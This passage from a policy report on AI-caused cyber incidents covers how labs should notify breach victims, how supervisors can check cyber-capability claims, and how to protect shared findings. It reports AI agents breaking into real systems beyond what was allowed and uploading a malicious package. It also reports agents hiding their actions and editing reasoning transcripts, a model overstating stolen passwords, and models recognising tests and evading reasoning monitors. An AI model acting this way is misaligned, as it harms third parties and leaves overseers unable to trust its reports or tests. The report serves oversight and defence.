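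2. Identify the organisation. An internet address may belong to a cloud provider with thousands of customers, so the lab may have to ask the provider whose system it was. It should not go back into the system to find out.
3. Reach the security team by a verified route. The phone number should come from the organisation's official website or the national cyber agency, and staff should keep trying until a named person confirms receipt. They should also offer a way to check that the warning is genuine, because a stranger announcing a break-in sounds much like a fraudster.
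4. Tell the relevant authority, usually the cyber agency in the victim's country.
5. Give the technical signs of the attack, such as times, internet addresses, the accounts and files involved, and any program the intruder left behind. The victim's staff can search their own records for these.
6. Update the warning as facts change. Each version needs a date and a plain statement of what the lab got wrong before.

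The first notice can be very short. For the Australian breach, it might have read:

> One of our AI agents entered your statistics portal without permission on 18 June, between 18:00 and 19:00 UTC. It read internal files and wrote at least one to your server. We don't yet know whether it reached other systems. Please save your logs from that day and disconnect the portal until you have checked it. Our security team answers this number day and night, and you can confirm it on our website.

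### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's report of 13 November 2025 on the group it calls GTG-1002 describes misuse by customers. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days it worked out how far the campaign reached, closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

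Some victims apparently heard within ten days of the discovery, which is fairly quick. But Anthropic gave no date for any individual warning, and "as appropriate" leaves it unclear whether the organisations that the group failed to breach were warned at all. They too had good reason to want a warning, since a state-backed group that fails once may well try again.

Claude, the model the attackers used, sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A lab that relies on the transcripts could therefore mistake a failed break-in for a successful one, and often only the victim can tell the difference. This is a good reason to contact the victim before the investigation is complete.

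The public report contained none of the technical signs that other organisations could have searched for, and some security specialists criticised Anthropic for this. The company may have given these signs to the victims privately.

### Break-ins by labs' own agents in July 2026

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the attack before the lab did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on 26 August.

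OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face about an attack it had not noticed. It traced the attack nine days after it began, four days after Hugging Face had announced it publicly. Labs could shorten this delay by searching their own records whenever a company announces a break-in that looks automated. Companies make such searches possible by publishing early, as Hugging Face did.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that 15 systems had run a malicious package that one of the models, Mythos 5, uploaded to PyPI, a public library of Python software. If the first breach happened in April, at least 13 weeks passed before the public heard about it, though Anthropic may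 have told the three organisations sooner.

The package makes the second step of the procedure harder. Anyone can download software from a public library, so the people who ran the package may have had no connection with the test. A lab in this position should tell the library's operator first, because the operator can remove the package and may have records of who downloaded it.

### The Medicare portal

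In the best-documented case, an experimental OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a website without permission while researching government spending on skin medicines. The website holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the government believes the agent saw no personal information.

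The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
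| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the flaw is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
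| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to email the government, and the news then took nine more days to reach the office. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the breach.

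OpenAI's security team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address where the public reports suspected flaws. Coordinated disclosure normally starts this way, but the approach suits someone who has only found a weakness, and OpenAI's own agent had already used this one. Services Australia treated the email as a report of a possible flaw and spent days checking that it existed. The agency has a round-the-clock security team, but the email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff check once a day.

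OpenAI's email explained roughly what the model had done, said the company had found no sign of access to patient records, and offered a briefing with evidence. But the government was not confident that it understood the agent's actions until the briefing 12 days later, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI could have saved time by proposing a same-day call.

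Services Australia shares some of the blame. Two years earlier, auditors had found its arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports. It also failed to notice the intrusion. A lab can't assume that a large public body will recognise an urgent message, so it needs someone there to confirm that they have read it.

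The case also shows why a warning may need updating. On the day of the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites, including that of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, appeared entirely normal. But the state's premier, Chris Minns, has said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the same bureau. The two men may be describing separate events. If not, Marles's reassurance was wrong, and the bureau needed a correction as much as the original notice.

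### Warning early or waiting for certainty

Labs have decent reasons to wait before warning a possible victim. Most odd-looking activity in billions of runs is presumably harmless, and a false alarm could make a hospital shut down its records system unnecessarily. If the first account understates the damage, the victim may stop investigating too soon.

The main argument for warning early is that the victim's evidence may not last. Suppose Services Australia kept its server logs for 90 days, an invented figure, so that the records of the break-in were deleted on 17 September. A warning on 12 August would have given investigators 36 days to copy them, while OpenAI's email would have left them seven. By the time staff confirmed the flaw, they would have had two days left.

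Other intruders may use the same way in while the lab investigates. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is roughly right, 29 days is far too long.

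Once a lab has good reason to think that an organisation has been breached, it should probably warn the victim within a day and say how sure it is. A warning such as "We think our agent read some files, but we have not confirmed it" is enough for the victim to save its logs. The lab can report failed attempts later and together, unless the same attacker is likely to return.

### Telling the victim or the national authority first

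Only the victim can disconnect its system and search its own records, so warning it through an intermediary delays both. A private firm may also want to speak to its lawyers before the government hears about the breach, and an authority like the NSA may have a conflict of interest.

A lab in San Francisco may not know whom to call at a government agency in Canberra, but a cyber agency usually does. It can also vouch for the warning and notice if the same intruder has targeted other organisations. Australia's national cyber security centre learned of the breach on 15 September, when Services Australia passed on the report. OpenAI could have told the centre five days earlier by contacting it directly.

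The lab can usually contact the victim and the authority within the same hour. It should go to the authority first if it can't identify the victim, can't get an answer from it, or suspects that someone in the victim's security team is involved. An attack on 30 organisations in several countries is harder to handle, because few labs have contacts in every cyber agency. The lab's home agency could pass the warning to its foreign counterparts while the lab calls the organisations that the attackers breached.

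### Naming the customer or protecting an investigation

If the lab's own agent broke in, the lab has no customer to protect, so it should identify itself to the victim immediately. Otherwise the victim may waste days looking for a criminal or a foreign spy.

If a customer used the model to attack an organisation, the victim has a reasonable claim to know who the customer was. It might recognise the name of a former employee whose password still works, or of a contractor who visits the building every week. Without the name, it may block the access used in the attack but miss other access the attacker still has.

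However, the account may be stolen, in which case the named customer is another victim. The lab may also owe the customer confidentiality under a contract or privacy law. And if the police are watching a suspect, a call from a victim could lead the suspect to destroy evidence.

A sensible default is for the lab to give the victim all the technical signs of the attack and give the police the attacker's name. The police can then decide when the victim may know the name. If the attacker still has access to the victim's building or systems, the lab should press the police for a decision the same day, because a successful prosecution later would not undo the harm.

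The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. A lab that wants a criminal investigation should therefore make a formal report to the police, or ask the victim to, rather than assume that a cyber agency will pass its message on.

### What OpenAI changed and what Australia plans

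In an apology published on 29 September, OpenAI wrote: "We also should have handled our response better." At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged problems with its protocols when he spoke to Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays BBC reporting.

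OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The company also said it would support mandatory disclosure. In September it had announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight.

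Forty-eight hours is much better than 29 days, but this is a single case, reported by the company itself, from a time when the Australian press and parliament were watching closely. A small firm without a premier to speak for it might wait longer. The new alarm covers tests, so it would also do little for organisations attacked by the company's customers, such as the victims of GTG-1002.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A search like this is useful to potential victims even when it finds nothing, though they have to trust that the lab knew what to look for.

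On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it commissioned in September. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. But the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a regulator that could impose penalties and evaluate models independently.

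Some of the plans directly address the failures in the Medicare case. The government wants to set a time limit for AI companies to inform affected parties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. That would go further than the American state laws. Albanese also said national standards due by the end of 2026 would require a proper method of notification, which should rule out an email to a public inbox. Agencies would get clearer instructions on when to escalate a report.

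Another recommendation is for the government to explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses, similar to existing Australian limits on how officials can use information about cyber incidents. By contrast, a further recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who supports criminal liability because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

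Walsh is probably right that fines alone won't deter the richest labs. But a lab that expects prosecution has a strong reason to delay its first warning for a month while its lawyers rewrite it. The protection for prompt disclosure could offset this if it also required the lab to warn the victim. Otherwise, a lab could qualify by reporting to the regulator on time without telling the organisation it had broken into.

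## Checking a lab's findings before acting on them

A bank supervisor who hears that a new model can break into company networks has to judge the lab's evidence. An organisation warned of a break-in can search its own records to see whether the warning is true, but the supervisor has no comparable records to search.

Labs have reasons to skew their findings in either direction. A model that sounds powerful attracts customers and investors, and an alarming result may help a lab argue for the laws it wants. A reassuring result lets the lab release the model sooner. Honest staff can also get the wrong answer by trying the wrong method or stopping too early. Even a correct laboratory result may not hold at a bank where people watch for intruders day and night.

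Alan Chan of GovAI described another problem to journalists in September (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Labs often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off, so their published tests may not match how they use the models themselves. Chan is hardly hostile to the labs, since he had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

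### Questions for the lab

A supervisor or security officer can ask six questions without any access to the model:

1. What did the lab test? The answer should name the version of the model and the exact skill. Finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it are different skills, and a model may be much better at one of them.
2. How many attempts did the model get, and how many succeeded? A lab could truthfully write "the model broke in" after one success in one attempt or one in 500.
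3. Which tools, computing budget and safeguards did it have? A test with the safeguards off shows what the lab's own agents or a thief with the weights could do. An ordinary customer might just get a refusal.
4. How does the result compare with what people can do? The lab should explain whether it timed experts or guessed how long they would take.
5. Who has repeated it? A second team that reruns the lab's tasks can catch mistakes, but it needs new tasks to show that the ability is general.
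6. What result would have shown the opposite? Ideally the lab wrote this down before the test. If nothing could have counted against the finding, the test is poor evidence for it.

### The British test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

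This supports a good part of Anthropic's claim, because a government body using its own tasks found that the model did better than any earlier one. But the test was easier than a real attack. AISI instructed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

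The test may also have understated the model's ability. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The April figures came from an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the early version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. Project Glasswing's partners had been using the newer version since April, so AISI's first report described a weaker model than the one they had.

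Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, although the success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely.

A bank needn't worry much about the exact rate, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a defended network, however, the first failure may alert the security team, and a simulation without a security team can't show how often that would happen.

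### Did Anthropic exaggerate?

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, weighs the evidence sceptics can point to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

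The comparison with GPT-5.5 rests partly on a mix-up. Some of the tests used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of skill at exploiting flaws, and estimated that the version Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The margins of error are wide, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

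The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. In May, 21 large software makers and other organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use to Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same code and budget. In June, Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws that was still hard enough for the best models. AISLE's evidence doesn't settle the question either, since recognising a flaw Mythos has already found may be easier than finding it first.

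Epoch AI also says that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and rates severity better than earlier models. Its severity ratings still seem to need checking, because Garrity found that software maintainers rated far fewer flaws as serious than Claude did.

Evidence that a model can exploit flaws matters more to a supervisor than evidence that it can find them, because a model that quickly turns a known flaw into a working attack leaves banks less time to install the patch. Anthropic's claim was therefore sound enough to justify asking banks to patch faster, even if earlier models could have found most of the flaws.

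### Results from later models

By December, newer models had made the argument about Mythos Preview much less important. AISI had spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results, which are in the table alongside the earlier ones.

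| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | May |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | December |
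| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the test could have had a different result. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A tester who expected the opposite result is less likely to have designed the test to produce this one.

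Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of the many caveats to AISI's finding. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network. The network had automated protection but no security team, lacked recent patches and ran without a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

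Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result doesn't prove a model could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

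For a bank with a good security team, the cost of a run is more informative than the 12 out of 12 result, which the bank should not read as its own chance of a break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the cost would stop few attackers who had the model without its safeguards. AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best ones, so Haigh expects them to reach comparable abilities during 2027. Attackers can usually strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a bank has roughly until then to prepare.

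### How far a test should change an estimate

A supervisor usually has some idea of the risk before she sees a test result. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into a typical bank. A test flags 90% of models that can and 10% of models that can't. If the test flags this model, she should raise her estimate to about 69%.

If 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test flags 180 of them, along with 80 of the 800 safe ones. Of the 260 flagged models, 180 are dangerous, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 20% to 69%. That still leaves a 31% chance that the finding is wrong. If she had started at 5%, the probability would have risen only to 32%.

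If a second, fully independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability that the model is dangerous rises to 95%. The second test would flag 162 of the 180 dangerous models and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so 162 of the 170 models flagged by both tests would be dangerous.

Two tests are seldom fully independent. The lab may give both teams the same version of the model and the same tools. Testers also borrow tasks from one another and sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, is a joint British and American study. Joint work brings in more expertise, but a supervisor should count it as one result.

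A second test loses the most value when it shares the first test's mistakes. Suppose half of the 80 false alarms came from a fault like Zero Energy's router setting, and the second team used the same network. The second test would wrongly flag those 40 models again, plus 10% of the other 40, making 44. The probability would then be 162/206, or 79%. If the second test repeated every error of the first, the probability would stay at 69%.

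The error rates here are invented, and real ones are hard to measure because nobody has a large set of models whose true abilities are known. The example still shows what a supervisor can ask of a second tester: different tasks, a separately built network and, if possible, a different way of accessing the model.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. The clues might be a company that doesn't exist or a task that resembles a published exercise. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, or hides what it can do, the results will be falsely reassuring.

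The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning, and people should assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than OpenAI's finding that the signs became more common. But if a model can recognise a test without saying so, evaluators can't conclude that it was unaware just because its reasoning doesn't mention testing.

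Evaluation awareness does little to weaken an alarming result about capability. A model can't break into Zero Energy by pretending, and if it was holding back, its real ability is greater. Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results much more. In the example above, a model that passes the first test has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous (20 of 740). If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise it and hide their ability, the test catches 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and a model that passes has a 13% chance of being dangerous (110 of 830).

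Tests of behaviour, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, are especially vulnerable. More realistic tests can help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation based on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. It also includes outside tests of the model's behaviour by AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that followed. A closed network protects the public, but it is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test.

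### Who can check a lab's work

| Checker | Typical access | Who pays | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tester | Unreleased models, often with safeguards off | Taxpayers | The lab may withdraw voluntary access |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, records and staff, if the terms allow | Depends on the terms | Daily work with the people under review |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the law or contract provides | Usually the lab | Wanting the lab's business again |
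| Incident investigator | Records of one event | Varies | The lab controls the records |

Government testers are usually the best choice for checking a cyber capability, because their results are comparable across labs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI's results supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models. That agreement is useful, though in this case a false alarm would have harmed OpenAI more than AISI. Government testers are not always available. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and had resumed most of its work only by 1 October.

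Embedded evaluators work inside a lab, an arrangement that the companies that signed September's White House accord have agreed to allow. They can see failed tests and internal models that an outside tester may never hear about. But they may also come to share the staff's assumptions, or hesitate to embarrass people they work with. Their access is of little use to a bank supervisor unless they can report a serious problem to someone outside the lab without its permission.

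Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised and reported every attempt, which covers several of the six questions. But if an auditor checks a lab only against the lab's own safety plan, a lab with a weak plan could pass easily. Supervisors should read an audit's scope before its conclusion, and find out who chose the auditor and whether the lab could end the contract after an unfavourable report.

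Specialist testers can improve a model before release, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants, including one without biological safeguards, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With only the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading DNA companies' screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A lab can fix a model's answers to one set of questions without fixing the underlying weakness, so the best way to confirm a fix would be to test the model on new questions that the lab hasn't seen.

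Incident investigators study what a model actually did, which avoids some of the artificiality of tests. In August 2026, the research non-profit METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Other labs would therefore not remove that motive by locking away the answers.

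Investigators can also be misled. Sam Manning of GovAI said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning, according to Gioino. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". An investigator should therefore get records that the agents could not edit, such as network logs from another company.

A check that the lab pays for can still be useful if the contract guarantees the checker access and the right to publish unfavourable results. A publicly funded tester who cannot publish may be less useful to a bank. When a decision is expensive, a supervisor should look for two checkers with different funding and different sources of evidence, such as a government test and an incident investigation, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

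### Acting before the check is complete

Organisations that wait for independent results before they start preparing may start too late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI released it on 17 November, but AISI didn't publish its results until 1 December. A bank that waited for them would have started preparing two weeks after the public got the model, though the public version had its safeguards on.

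The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, by Ziosi and others, describes the same difficulty for lawmakers, who may entrench a bad policy if they respond too soon or leave people exposed if they wait. Banks and their supervisors have an easier choice, because many of their precautions are cheap or easy to reverse.

Suppose an unprepared bank would lose $10 million if a lab's finding is true. A $1 million precaution that would prevent the loss is worth taking whenever the probability that the finding is true is above 10%. At the 20% starting estimate in the earlier example, the bank should go ahead without waiting for a test. If only an $8 million replacement of an old system would prevent the loss, the probability has to exceed 80%. One positive test would raise it to 69%, which is too low to justify the replacement, but a second independent positive test would raise it enough.

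Many precautions are worthwhile even if the finding turns out to be wrong. In December the NCSC advised organisations to remove unnecessary connections to the internet, patch flaws within hours, keep tested backups and practise recovery, all of which also protect against human attackers. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that the danger comes from old weaknesses that attackers can now exploit on a much larger scale, rather than from new kinds of attack.

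A supervisor should usually wait for an independent check before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as making every bank abandon a widely used product. If waiting looks dangerous, she can order a temporary restriction that expires in 30 days unless new evidence supports it. Supervisors and banks should be even slower to act on reassuring findings. If a lab reports that its new model can't break into banks, a bank should keep its existing protections at least until someone outside the lab has tested it too.

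## Protecting the information and limiting its use

A supervisor who checks a finding properly learns details that would also help an attacker, a rival lab or a share trader. The lab takes a risk too, since a regulator could fine it for what it admits and an intelligence agency could keep a flaw secret to use in its own attacks. A confidentiality agreement can deal with some of these dangers, but others need a law. As of late November, the main American law was due to expire on 11 December 2026.

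### Leaks

Once the lab has cut a finding down to what the recipient needs, it can control who reads the shortened version. Security teams often label documents with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams.

| TLP label | Who may read the document | A finding it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals the sender gives it to | Details of an unpatched flaw, for the maker's engineers |
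| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A technical report for a government tester |
| AMBER | Those people, plus clients who need it to protect themselves | A warning for a firm that runs software for small banks |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A summary of a criminal group's methods, for banks |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The announcement of a patch |

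AMBER and AMBER+STRICT are easy to confuse, and a cloud provider that does so could mistakenly send a warning to thousands of clients. According to its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), CISA follows the labels when it passes information to companies, state governments and foreign partners. But a label creates no legal duty by itself, so a lab that wants to be able to sue over a leak needs a contract. TLP also limits only who may read a document, so it doesn't prevent a banker who is allowed to read it from trading on the information.

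The contract can require the recipient to name each reader and keep a log of who opened the document. The lab can also give each reader a slightly different version, so it can trace a leaked copy. These measures discourage leaks and help the lab investigate them, but a log doesn't show whether someone photographed the screen.

The lab can insist that people read the few most dangerous pages, such as working attack code, in a secure room without phones or an internet connection. This works for a government tester who has to judge the evidence, but not for a bank that has to search its own records for an intruder, because the bank's staff need to take away a list of, say, 200 internet addresses to search for.

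A newer risk is that a reader pastes the report into a chatbot to get a summary. If another lab runs the chatbot, the finding may end up on a competitor's servers without anyone meaning to leak it. The agreement should specify which AI tools readers may use, if any.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

A small group of outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced that about 40 organisations would get it. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April, writes that the group belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members looked for information about unreleased models. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models.

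One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group made its guess using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A person familiar with the matter said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The evidence for the break-in is fairly good, but it all comes from Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm or deny the rest of the story. None of these accounts suggests that one of the 40 organisations leaked the model or that anyone stole its weights.

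The group still had access when Bloomberg reported it two weeks later, so Anthropic had either failed to notice or failed to shut the group out. A hard-to-guess address gives very little protection against someone who has a contractor's login and tries likely addresses. A portal for confidential findings could fail in the same way. Each reader should have a personal account that opens only the documents meant for them, and the portal should raise an alarm the first time anyone not on the list logs in. A lab that estimates its leak risk from the number of recipients should also count the recipients' contractors and its own.

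Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the intruders had Mythos before CISA did. Even when a short list of recipients keeps intruders out, it also excludes some defenders. In this case it excluded CISA and failed to stop the intruders.

### Public-records laws and subpoenas

An agency that guards a report carefully may still have to hand it over to a journalist or a court. California's SB 53 addresses requests from journalists by exempting incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents. A lab that volunteers any other finding to a California agency must rely on the general exemptions in the records law.

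New York's Freedom of Information Law exempts trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life. It also exempts records whose release would weaken the computer security of an agency or of an organisation that shared information with it, which should protect most cyber findings. But the agency may have to defend each refusal in court, so the lab can't be certain in advance that its findings will stay confidential.

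The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) exempts classified records, confidential business information and material from bank examinations from disclosure. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab should therefore get that promise in writing before it sends anything.

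The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's general law on access to documents also has exceptions for public security and commercial interests. A strong enough public interest in disclosure can override the commercial exception but not the security one, so a lab should explain how a leak would threaten public security as well as how it would harm the lab commercially.

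A public-records exemption generally doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that flaw data sent to the new federal clearinghouse could later be subpoenaed. Warnings sent to banks carry a similar risk. If a bank receives a warning in April and criminals use the flaw in June, its customers' lawyers will want the warning as proof that the bank knew, so some banks might prefer not to be told.

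A 2022 law on cyber incident reports from critical firms offers better protection. It exempts the reports from federal and state public-records laws and preserves trade-secret protection, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text. The reports can't be used as evidence, but the underlying facts are still open to discovery. Customers could still prove that a bank failed to install a patch, but not by using its report to the government. No equivalent law covers a lab's voluntary warning to a bank. The lab can only require the bank to tell it quickly about a subpoena and to ask the court to keep the warning sealed.

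### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

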